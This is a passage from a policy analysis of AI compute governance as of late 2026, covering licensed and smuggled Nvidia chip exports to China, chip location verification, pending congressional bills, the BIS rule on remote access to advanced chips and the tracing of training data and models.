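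The public did not know how many chips the department had approved until November 2026, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) put the total at 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips. The records run to 11 May and include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

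Accounts of H200 exports to China seem to conflict mostly because they describe different months. Feith told the Senate that China had received none as of April, and Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia announced on an earnings call in November that it had stopped selling H200s under licence.

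It is unclear how many H200s, if any, reached China between mid-May and the halt. Eastland writes that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from "less-advanced chips" in the region in the three months to October, but doesn't name the models. These could include H200s if "less-advanced" means less advanced than Blackwell. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for at most 96,000 H200s, or about 11% of the chips approved.

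Counting licensed chips as delivered would be a serious error. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal about 880,000 H100s, nearly a third of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's researchers estimated for all of China.

American policy may not be the only reason the chips did not ship. Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing want Chinese developers to rely on Huawei, and that others may be holding out for Blackwells. Some buyers may already have had access to better chips through smuggling, rented computing or purchases abroad.

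### Estimating how many chips went to China illegally

Licensing records don't include smuggled chips, so analysts have to infer how many there are. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of about 660,000. He does not explain how Epoch AI made the estimate.

Analysts can make such an estimate by subtraction. One method starts with the number of chips sold into a region and subtracts those found in its data centres and those its companies lawfully resold. Another starts with the computing that Chinese companies appear to use and subtracts the amount supplied by domestic chips, legal imports and computing rented abroad. Both methods turn modest percentage errors into large ones. If a region bought a million chips and analysts locate 800,000, give or take 10%, then between 120,000 and 280,000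 are missing.

The top of Epoch's range is more than five times the bottom, so the median deserves little weight on its own. Feith describes the median as about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. With ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million, the median would be about 24% and the full range would be 10% to 57%. Even these percentages are more precise than the evidence supports, because China's total depends on how many smuggled chips the analyst assumes.

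Court cases provide firmer evidence, but about much smaller numbers of chips. In a Texas case, a company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, some of which never left the country. Their pleas established that buyers in China were getting restricted chips through American intermediaries.

In a much larger case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026, alleging a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted chips to China through Malaysia. The allegations have not yet been proven. If an eight-GPU server costs $300,000 to $400,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 to 67,000 GPUs, but the indictment does not establish that all of them reached China.

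Adding up such cases gives a minimum at best, because prosecutors charge only what they discover and think they can prove. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at the Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with his company's chips into China. His admission makes the problem harder to dismiss but does not narrow Epoch's range.

### Checking where a chip is

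Most of the records described above were made at the time of sale. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Congress took up in 2026, would add later evidence by directing the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, chip companies would also have to report suspected misuse, and the department would study other ways to prevent theft and diversion.

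One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a computer at a known place. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia or Singapore but not in Shanghai, because a reply from there, about 3,700 kilometres away, would take at least 37 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because congested networks and indirect cables also cause delays. Regulators would need trusted computers in many places, and the method would rarely show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

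Nvidia already had software for verifying the location of its chips. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) described it as an optional update that used security features built into the chips. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang first testified to Congress, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the tool, which it calls Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) reports that customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits.

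A read-only program on each server collects data about the hardware and sends it to an online service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the tool also checks cryptographically that components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists only basic compatibility for the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. The H200s that the US government approved for China would therefore get the weaker check.

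Nvidia's method for verifying locations is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking system uses server data and communication delays. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not said how it will check locations during audits or when the requirement starts.

Nvidia says the tool currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If these are a mix of H100s and B200s, they account for about 0.5% to 1.3% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025. The requirement will raise that share, but it applies only to neoclouds abroad, so an ordinary company that buys its own servers would not have to use the software.

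Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, and it is creating senior posts for compliance, security and intelligence. It has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it adjusts to the tighter rules. If so, a fall in those countries' imports in late 2026 may show only that legal sales stopped.

An industry group that includes Nvidia used to argue that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's own announcement weakens that objection, at least for simple checks by cooperative customers. It does not show that the checks would work against someone determined to defeat them, which is the most important case for smuggling. A government might also hesitate to rely on data from the company that profits from the sales. Independent inspectors could visit a sample of sites and compare the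 serial numbers they find with Nvidia's records.

Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server reseller with a hub in Malaysia, worries that the new rules are "vilifying an entire region". In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he says that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance, but that he would adopt Nvidia's software if it helped them get approval. Regulators could offset some of the burden on those customers by giving faster licences to buyers who accept location checks.

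Foreign buyers may also come to distrust American chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible back doors in the H20, and Nvidia denied there were any. Nvidia has published the program's code, which lets customers see what it collects, but this cannot reassure a government that objects to American officials knowing where its computers are.

Even a perfect location check cannot show who is renting a chip, so the team also needs the operator's customer records.

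### Whether chip controls slowed Chinese AI

Feith argues that the controls have worked where they target real chokepoints. His clearest example is the Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China. He puts Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and says the gap could reach 17 times in 2027. He also cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is a major constraint.

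The American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington, is less confident. It points out that smuggling continues because officials cannot track chips at scale, that allies have often had looser rules, and that American companies face more paperwork and lose sales. It also cites DeepSeek's models as evidence that developers can adapt to less compute, and notes that similar Western export controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it.

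Feith treats smuggling as proof that the controls hurt China, since nobody would take the risk for chips they could easily replace. The Forum treats it as a sign that the controls can be evaded. Both can be true, and how many chips were smuggled matters more than whether smuggling occurred. If the total was 290,000 H100 equivalents, smuggling would have recovered a modest part of what China lost. If it was 1.6 million, smuggling may have supplied more than half of the country's computing power, and the controls would have worked mostly by making chips more expensive and harder to maintain.

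DeepSeek is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears. Its model cost roughly a tenth as much as GPT-4 but came out 21 months later, and the general trend of costs falling 3.9-fold each year would predict a drop of about 11-fold over that period. DeepSeek also reported using H800s, which the 2022 rule still allowed companies to sell, so its success is better evidence of a gap in that rule than of what developers can do without advanced chips.

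China's shortage of compute does not prove Feith's case either. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but Goldman Sachs expected America's largest technology companies to outspend China's by nearly the same ratio in 2026. Lower Chinese spending, rather than export controls, might therefore explain much of the gap. But Chinese companies may be spending less because they cannot buy the chips they want. Their executives say this is the reason, though it may also be a convenient excuse to give investors for poor results.

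If the H200s went unshipped because Beijing was discouraging purchases, part of China's shortage in the spring of 2026 was its own choice. American licensing terms may also have put buyers off, and the available records do not show how much each contributed.

Critics also argue that controls push China to build its own industry. Feith replies that China became a leader in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American restrictions, so its drive for self-reliance has other causes. That shows China would have tried to make its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have affected how quickly it tried and how much Chinese customers paid domestic suppliers.

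Chinese companies also stock up on equipment when they expect tighter rules. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. The newspaper adds that sales to China help fund the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. In response to concerns about Nvidia's lost market share, Feith argues that the United States should also count its cloud services, models and applications, and that selling chips to China could help Chinese companies compete with all three abroad.

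The controls have probably reduced the amount of advanced computing in China, mainly by keeping its factories from using EUV machines. There is much weaker evidence on how much they have delayed Chinese models, because better algorithms, rented compute and smuggled chips all offset the loss to an unknown degree. The American Action Forum concludes that Congress should expect controls to slow China rather than stop it. Feith also says that the controls deny China time, so the two disagree mainly about the size of the effect and whether it justifies the controls.

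### The bills before Congress

The Commerce Department can currently approve chip exports without asking Congress, but the AI OVERWATCH Act would limit that discretion. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the bill as first introduced in the House would make the department notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences for China, giving Congress time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Congress's power to block sales would be limited, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding a veto takes two-thirds majorities.

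Later versions go further and forbid some sales outright. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Three days later, Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips for China and other countries of concern. Her account is the better guide because it follows the final negotiations. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the ban would last until at least the end of June 2028. Faisal reports that Congress would still get its 30-day window for other advanced chips. The bill also has provisions against Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Feith says it would speed up exports to trusted allies.

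Supporters wanted to attach the bill to the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. In 2025, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign that kept a similar measure out of the previous defence bill. That measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese customers could. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued against attaching chip restrictions to the new bill and urged Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

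On 23 November, restrictions on powerful chips were still only a proposed Senate amendment to the bill, and the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable. By 4 December, according to Eastland's unnamed sources, congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed to include three measures with few changes: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

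Negotiators had not yet released the text of the final defence bill on that date, so its exact chip thresholds and exceptions were unknown. Both chambers also still had to pass it. Donald Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwells, so he is unlikely to veto the bill over that ban. He reversed his position on the H20 in 2025, but the bill would prevent him from doing the same with Blackwells for at least 18 months.

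## Following computing power sold as a service

An engineer in Shenzhen who wants to use Nvidia chips in Malaysia needs an account with a provider, a way to pay and an internet connection. She uploads her program and training data, the provider's software assigns her servers, and she controls the run from her desk. She then downloads the trained model, which may fit on a portable hard drive. No chip has crossed a border, so customs offices have no record of what she did. The provider can rent the same servers to a bank in London the next day.

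### Providers and contracts

Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out AI chips alongside storage, databases and office software. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave rent out little else, often to a few very large customers. Resellers own few or no chips, so they lease capacity from another provider and sell it in smaller amounts. Governments pay for national clouds, mainly for researchers and local companies. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, for example, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Many providers get their building and power from a landlord, who may never learn who uses the chips.

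The contract determines how much the customer controls and how much the provider sees:

| Contract | What the customer controls | What the provider normally sees | Main use to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved cluster | Whole servers for months or years | Customer, number of chips, dates, power draw, volume of network traffic | Large training runs |
| Hourly rental | Software on a few servers | The same, plus the start and end of each session | Experiments and small training runs |
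| Access to a hosted model | Only the questions it sends | Questions and answers, unless the contract limits this | Finished answers, or material for distillation |

A frontier developer usually needs a reserved cluster, because thousands of chips have to stay available in one place for weeks. Access to a hosted model doesn't let a customer train anything on the provider's chips.

### What a provider can and cannot see

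A provider has to measure use in order to send a bill, and the usual unit is the GPU-hour, one chip rented for one hour. The example chip from earlier sections runs at 40% of a full speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so one GPU-hour gives

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours, which costs about $21 million at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. A team with only the invoices could estimate how much computing a customer bought, but not what the customer used it for.

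Power and network records give some clues about whether chips are training a model or running one for users. In a classic training run, thousands of chips work near full load for weeks and exchange data at regular intervals. When a model is serving the public, the load rises and falls with users' waking hours. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and adjusting it based on the results. The attempts use the same kind of computing as serving customers, so load patterns are weaker evidence than they used to be.

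Cloud providers usually cannot see their customers' models or data. Contracts forbid them to look, customers encrypt their files, and recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted in memory during the computation. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after journalists alerted it to the unit's reported use of them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data.

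### Why an assessment tracks these companies

One large provider may serve both OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, as well as hundreds of smaller developers in dozens of countries. It keeps records of each customer's name, payment details and usage. It can refuse a customer or cancel an account within minutes, whereas a government needs another government's help to recover exported chips. Cancelling an account does not recover a model the customer has already downloaded.

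Resale causes several of the gaps in these records. Suppose a neocloud owns 10,000 chips and leases 6,000 to a reseller, which rents 5,000 of them to four developers. If both companies report their capacity, a team that adds the reports together counts 16,000 chips instead of 10,000. The neocloud's files also list only the reseller for the leased chips, so the team needs the reseller's records to find the four developers. Any of the four could be a new company set up to hide its owner.

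A customer can also split its work among providers. This is hard for one large training run, because the chips must exchange data constantly and links between sites are much slower than links within one. Experiments, data generation and answering users' requests are much easier to divide. The $21 million bill, spread over ten providers, becomes ten unremarkable bills of $2.1 million. A team would notice the total only if all ten providers reported to it and it could match the names the customer used.

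Privacy limits what governments can reasonably collect. Customer lists are commercial secrets, and a state that knew every user's activity could misuse the information. ControlAI's draft bill reduces this problem by not requiring disclosure of the content of customers' work. It does require disclosure of the purpose, but the provider will often know only what the customer chose to say.

A British law could not compel a provider in Malaysia with no British business to answer, but Malaysia may soon collect some of this information itself. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help count the chips but would not identify the tenants.

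### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia processors and was an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. In 2024, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, lent it money through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) credits the Financial Times with the details of the loan and puts Speedmatrix's assets at about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. If these were all eight-GPU servers at $300,000 to $400,000 each, Speedmatrix would have had about 43,000 to 57,000 GPUs. The true number is probably lower, since data-centre companies also own other assets.

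American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it had sent restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China through arrangements designed to evade export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the following month, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports. American and Singaporean officials also conducted an on-site inspection and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

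The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that this happened after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents, though a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 29 October 2026, the Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. China called the spying claim groundless, and even if the claim is true, it would not show where any chip went.

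On 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement about the investigation and promised to prosecute any crimes that "may have occurred". Six days later, Commerce added Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List: Apex, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). Officials will normally refuse licences to supply any of them.

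The department based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not say any diversion had happened. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips, and plans to challenge its listing. An assessment team should therefore record the listing as a fact and the diversion as an allegation.

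How Megaspeed's servers should be counted also depends on where they are. If the company sent them to China, they count as smuggled chips. If they stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers used them remotely, they count as Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. That kind of rental was often legal before November 2026.

Chris McGuire, who used to work on export controls at the National Security Council, thinks the listing will have little effect. In HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), he objects that the department did not subject Megaspeed to a provision that extends American controls to products made abroad. Megaspeed could therefore still buy foreign-made chips unless another American rule covers them, as one probably does for the most advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a similar provision for advanced chips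 still applies worldwide. Since 19 November, a company like Megaspeed has also needed a licence to receive such chips in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to treat rented computing as outside its rules. It advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider keeps the chips and sends the user no controlled software or technology.

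BIS now says some rentals already needed a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives two examples: a restricted company that bought the chips, and one that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the licence requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's claims about past rentals open to dispute.

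The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a broader control on 15 November 2026 and filed the text the next day, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because a presidential order changed the official term. It therefore covers ordinary AI chips, whether or not a customer is trying to build ASI.

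The rule applies to foreign data centres that use advanced chips made in America, or made abroad with American technology. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for sites run by American companies. The restricted customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through its Singapore subsidiary.

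The rule applies once these customers have access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined processing performance of the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758,

and a customer can use 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. For Blackwell chips the limit is only about 300 to 330, fewer than five NVL72 racks. The threshold counts speed and, on a plain reading, ignores time. A tenant that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a whole year does not, although it can do about 320 times as much computing.

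Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips among several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked" data centres that share resources and workloads as one system. The rule also covers work done for a restricted company through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary if an unrestricted customer uses the data centre to train, help train or provide a model for a Chinese company.

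The licence is for exporting or transferring the hardware. A supplier needs it before shipping chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give restricted customers this much computing power. If a data centre begins doing so later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. BIS will consider applications case by case. Operators of sites that already served such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

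One exemption lets a data centre provide computing for a system that only ranks or suggests products and content, such as an online shop's recommender, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

Suppliers must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, the supplier is presumed to know about a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers must keep records of these checks and warn recipients that a later change of use may need approval. These records could be very useful to an assessment team, but a British team could see them only if the suppliers or BIS cooperated.

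The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

### Proposals to reach the rental itself

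BIS regulates rentals indirectly, through the export or transfer of hardware. This appears to leave a large gap, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia uses hardware that never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, could close this gap. According to Kasanmascheff, it would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment if the department decided the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

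The act would give the department a power but leave officials to decide which customers and how much computing to cover, so the resulting controls could be stricter or looser than the November rule. By 4 December the Senate had not passed the act, and it was not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported leaders had cleared for the defence bill. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A November draft of one of the three bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, added its own ban on remote access to the most advanced chips.

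Other proposals would have providers identify or report customers without requiring a licence for each large rental. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when Joe Biden left office a year later.

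Chip licences introduced a narrower requirement. Under the January policy for selling H200s to China (Federal Register, 2026), the recipient has to screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote access. A Chinese data centre is therefore screening customers on behalf of the American government, and that screening would be hard to check from outside.

In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Gottheimer said China should not be able to get around controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reporting puts little burden on providers, but it depends on them looking for misuse.

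### A Welsh data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Welsh company owns 4,000 H100s, which it bought lawfully in 2025. Since March 2026, it has rented 1,500 of them (37.5%) to the British subsidiary of a Shanghai-based robotics company. The subsidiary uses them to train models. At 15,832 TPP each, the rented chips total about 23.7 million TPP.

| Rule or proposal | Result for the Welsh company |
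|---|---|
| American rules before 19 November 2026 | Probably no licence, because the tenant did not buy the chips and uses less than half of the site |
| November 2026 rule | Must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, because the tenant has almost twice the threshold |
| Remote Access Security Act | Might need a licence for the rental itself, depending on how Commerce used its new power |
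| Customer identification proposal of 2024 | No duty, because the company is neither American nor a reseller for an American cloud |
| Cloud Security Act | No licence; the bill concerns voluntary reports |
| ControlAI's draft bill for Britain | If officials register the company, it reports the tenant's share, but the rental needs no licence |

The Welsh company could avoid the American licence by cutting the tenant back to 757 chips. The tenant could then rent the other 743 from an unrelated company in Norway. Both sites would stay within the threshold, and their operators might not know about each other. BIS might treat the sites as linked if the tenant connected them to work as one system, but it would first have to discover the connection.

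If the Welsh company instead kept the tenant at 757 chips and gave another 400 to an unrelated Chinese tenant, the two would have 18.3 million TPP between them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule is unclear on whether to count separate restricted customers together. The company could ask BIS or, to be safe, apply for a licence.

### Industry objections

Most published objections come from law firms that advise the industry. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority to impose the whole rule. BIS had told companies for years that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS answers that the rule is "a logical extension" of existing controls, since the same companies already face limits on buying these chips. That is a good policy argument, but the legal case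 depends on treating the arrival of a new tenant as a transfer of the hardware. Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the act.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

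WilmerHale also call the threshold notably low. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence. At the speeds assumed above, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is far below what a developer would need to lead the field. It looks more reasonable as a limit on developers who are catching up. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. A tenant just below the threshold could use that many GPU-hours in about five months.

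The checks on customers will be expensive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that data centres may need information about their customers' customers, which existing contracts often don't entitle them to. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises even companies that finance data centres to review their exposure. Supporters can reply that banks already have to identify the owners of their corporate customers, and that a data centre can do the same without reading anyone's files. But such checks depend on how well people do them. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has asked publicly whether Nvidia really knew its client.

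The objection about timing is harder to answer. Existing providers must have obtained a licence by 17 February, so a careful operator who applies before then could still miss the deadline because officials were slow. The rule also doesn't define the "significant volume" of computing for which existing services need a licence, although WilmerHale think BIS means the same 12 million TPP. The public can comment until 19 January, but the rule applies in the meantime. BIS could fix much of this by publishing a definition and letting operators continue while their applications are pending.

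Chinese tenants could also move to data centres that use Huawei chips. They would need more electricity for the same compute, and Huawei may not have enough chips to sell. An assessment team would lose information if tenants moved, because a provider that buys nothing from American suppliers has no reason to keep customer records for those suppliers.

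## Tracing data, models and skilled people

The robotics company that rents chips in Wales can send its finished model home to Shanghai over the internet. If the model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the file is about a terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection can carry it in

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes, unseen by customs, and the original stays in Wales. A team that counts chips can assume that a chip in Shanghai is no longer in Wales. It cannot assume this about data or models, so it has to find out who has access to them.

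A single server with eight H200s can run the copy. Its memory, about 1.1 terabytes, holds the whole model and leaves a little room for users' requests. A researcher, unlike a model, can work in only one place at a time, though she can teach others what she knows.

### Where training data comes from

| Source | Main suppliers | How it crosses borders | Known size or price | What a team could measure |
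|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Common Crawl (US), developers' own crawlers | Free download | Billions of pages per crawl | Size of each public crawl |
| Licensed archives | News publishers, Reddit, book publishers | File transfer under contract | Reportedly $20–25 million a year from Amazon to the New York Times (2025) | Contracts that companies disclose |
| Human labelling and expert feedback | Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor (US), with workers in many countries | Tasks go out, answers come back | Over $1.5 million a day from Mercor to its contractors (2025) | Spending and hours worked |
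| Machine-generated data | Developers' own models, or a rival's | Over a network | Price of the computing or of access to the model | Little from outside |
| Practice environments | Mechanize, Surge AI, Mercor (US) | Software download | Reportedly over $1 billion a year under discussion at Anthropic (2025) | Spending and number of tasks |

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, publishes a new copy of billions of web pages roughly every month. Every developer can download the same pages, so counting them doesn't help identify who could build ASI. Training text also takes up little space. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about four bytes per token, that is 59 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. Developers differ more in how they filter the text, and most keep their methods secret.

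Developers of open-weight models often publish how much text they trained them on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that these models' training data per active parameter (a parameter the model uses for a given token) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as the best-known guideline from 2022 recommended. A team could track this trend only among developers who publish their figures.

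Prices for archives are hard to compare. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. That sum is compensation for piracy, and the same text can be far cheaper to acquire legally. The judge had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the text, and a second-hand book costs a few dollars.

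Human work is easier to trace because somebody has to pay the workers. In 2021 and 2022, Kenyans who labelled harmful text for OpenAI through a contractor earned less than $2 an hour. Developers now also want doctors, lawyers and programmers to write hard questions and grade the answers. Mercor, which recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it had about 30,000 of them and paid an average of over $85 an hour. If it pays them $1.5 million a day in total, that rate implies about 17,600 hours of work, or 2,200 people working eight-hour days. Counting all 30,000 as full-time workers would therefore overestimate the labour nearly 14-fold.

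A labelling company also learns what its customers plan to train, because it receives their instructions. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion in June 2025, Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with the company. An assessment team could learn much from the same instructions, so developers would resist handing them over.

Machine-generated data is the hardest kind to detect, and a useful amount can be small enough to email. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. These details come from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

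Practice environments supply the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. An environment might consist of a copy of an online shop, a list of purchases to make and a program that checks the orders. A team could count environments or add up what developers spend on them. Both measures are imperfect, because a model can attempt the same task thousands of times and may learn nothing from a badly written one. Spending is probably the better measure, since developers have little reason to keep buying environments that don't help.

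### Existing models and the open-weight lag

Leahy and Alfour treat AI systems already in circulation as precursors, alongside compute. A developer can train an existing model further, use it to write or grade training examples for a new one, or have it write the code for the next training run. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do all of this without its maker's knowledge. A closed model runs only on servers its maker controls, so the maker can monitor customers and cut them off.

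Downloading a free model can replace a lot of computing. Epoch estimates that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The example chip from earlier sections would need about 4 million hours to do that much computing, at a cost of about $12 million at $3 an hour. Anyone who starts from Kimi K2.5 avoids that cost and the cost of Moonshot's failed experiments.

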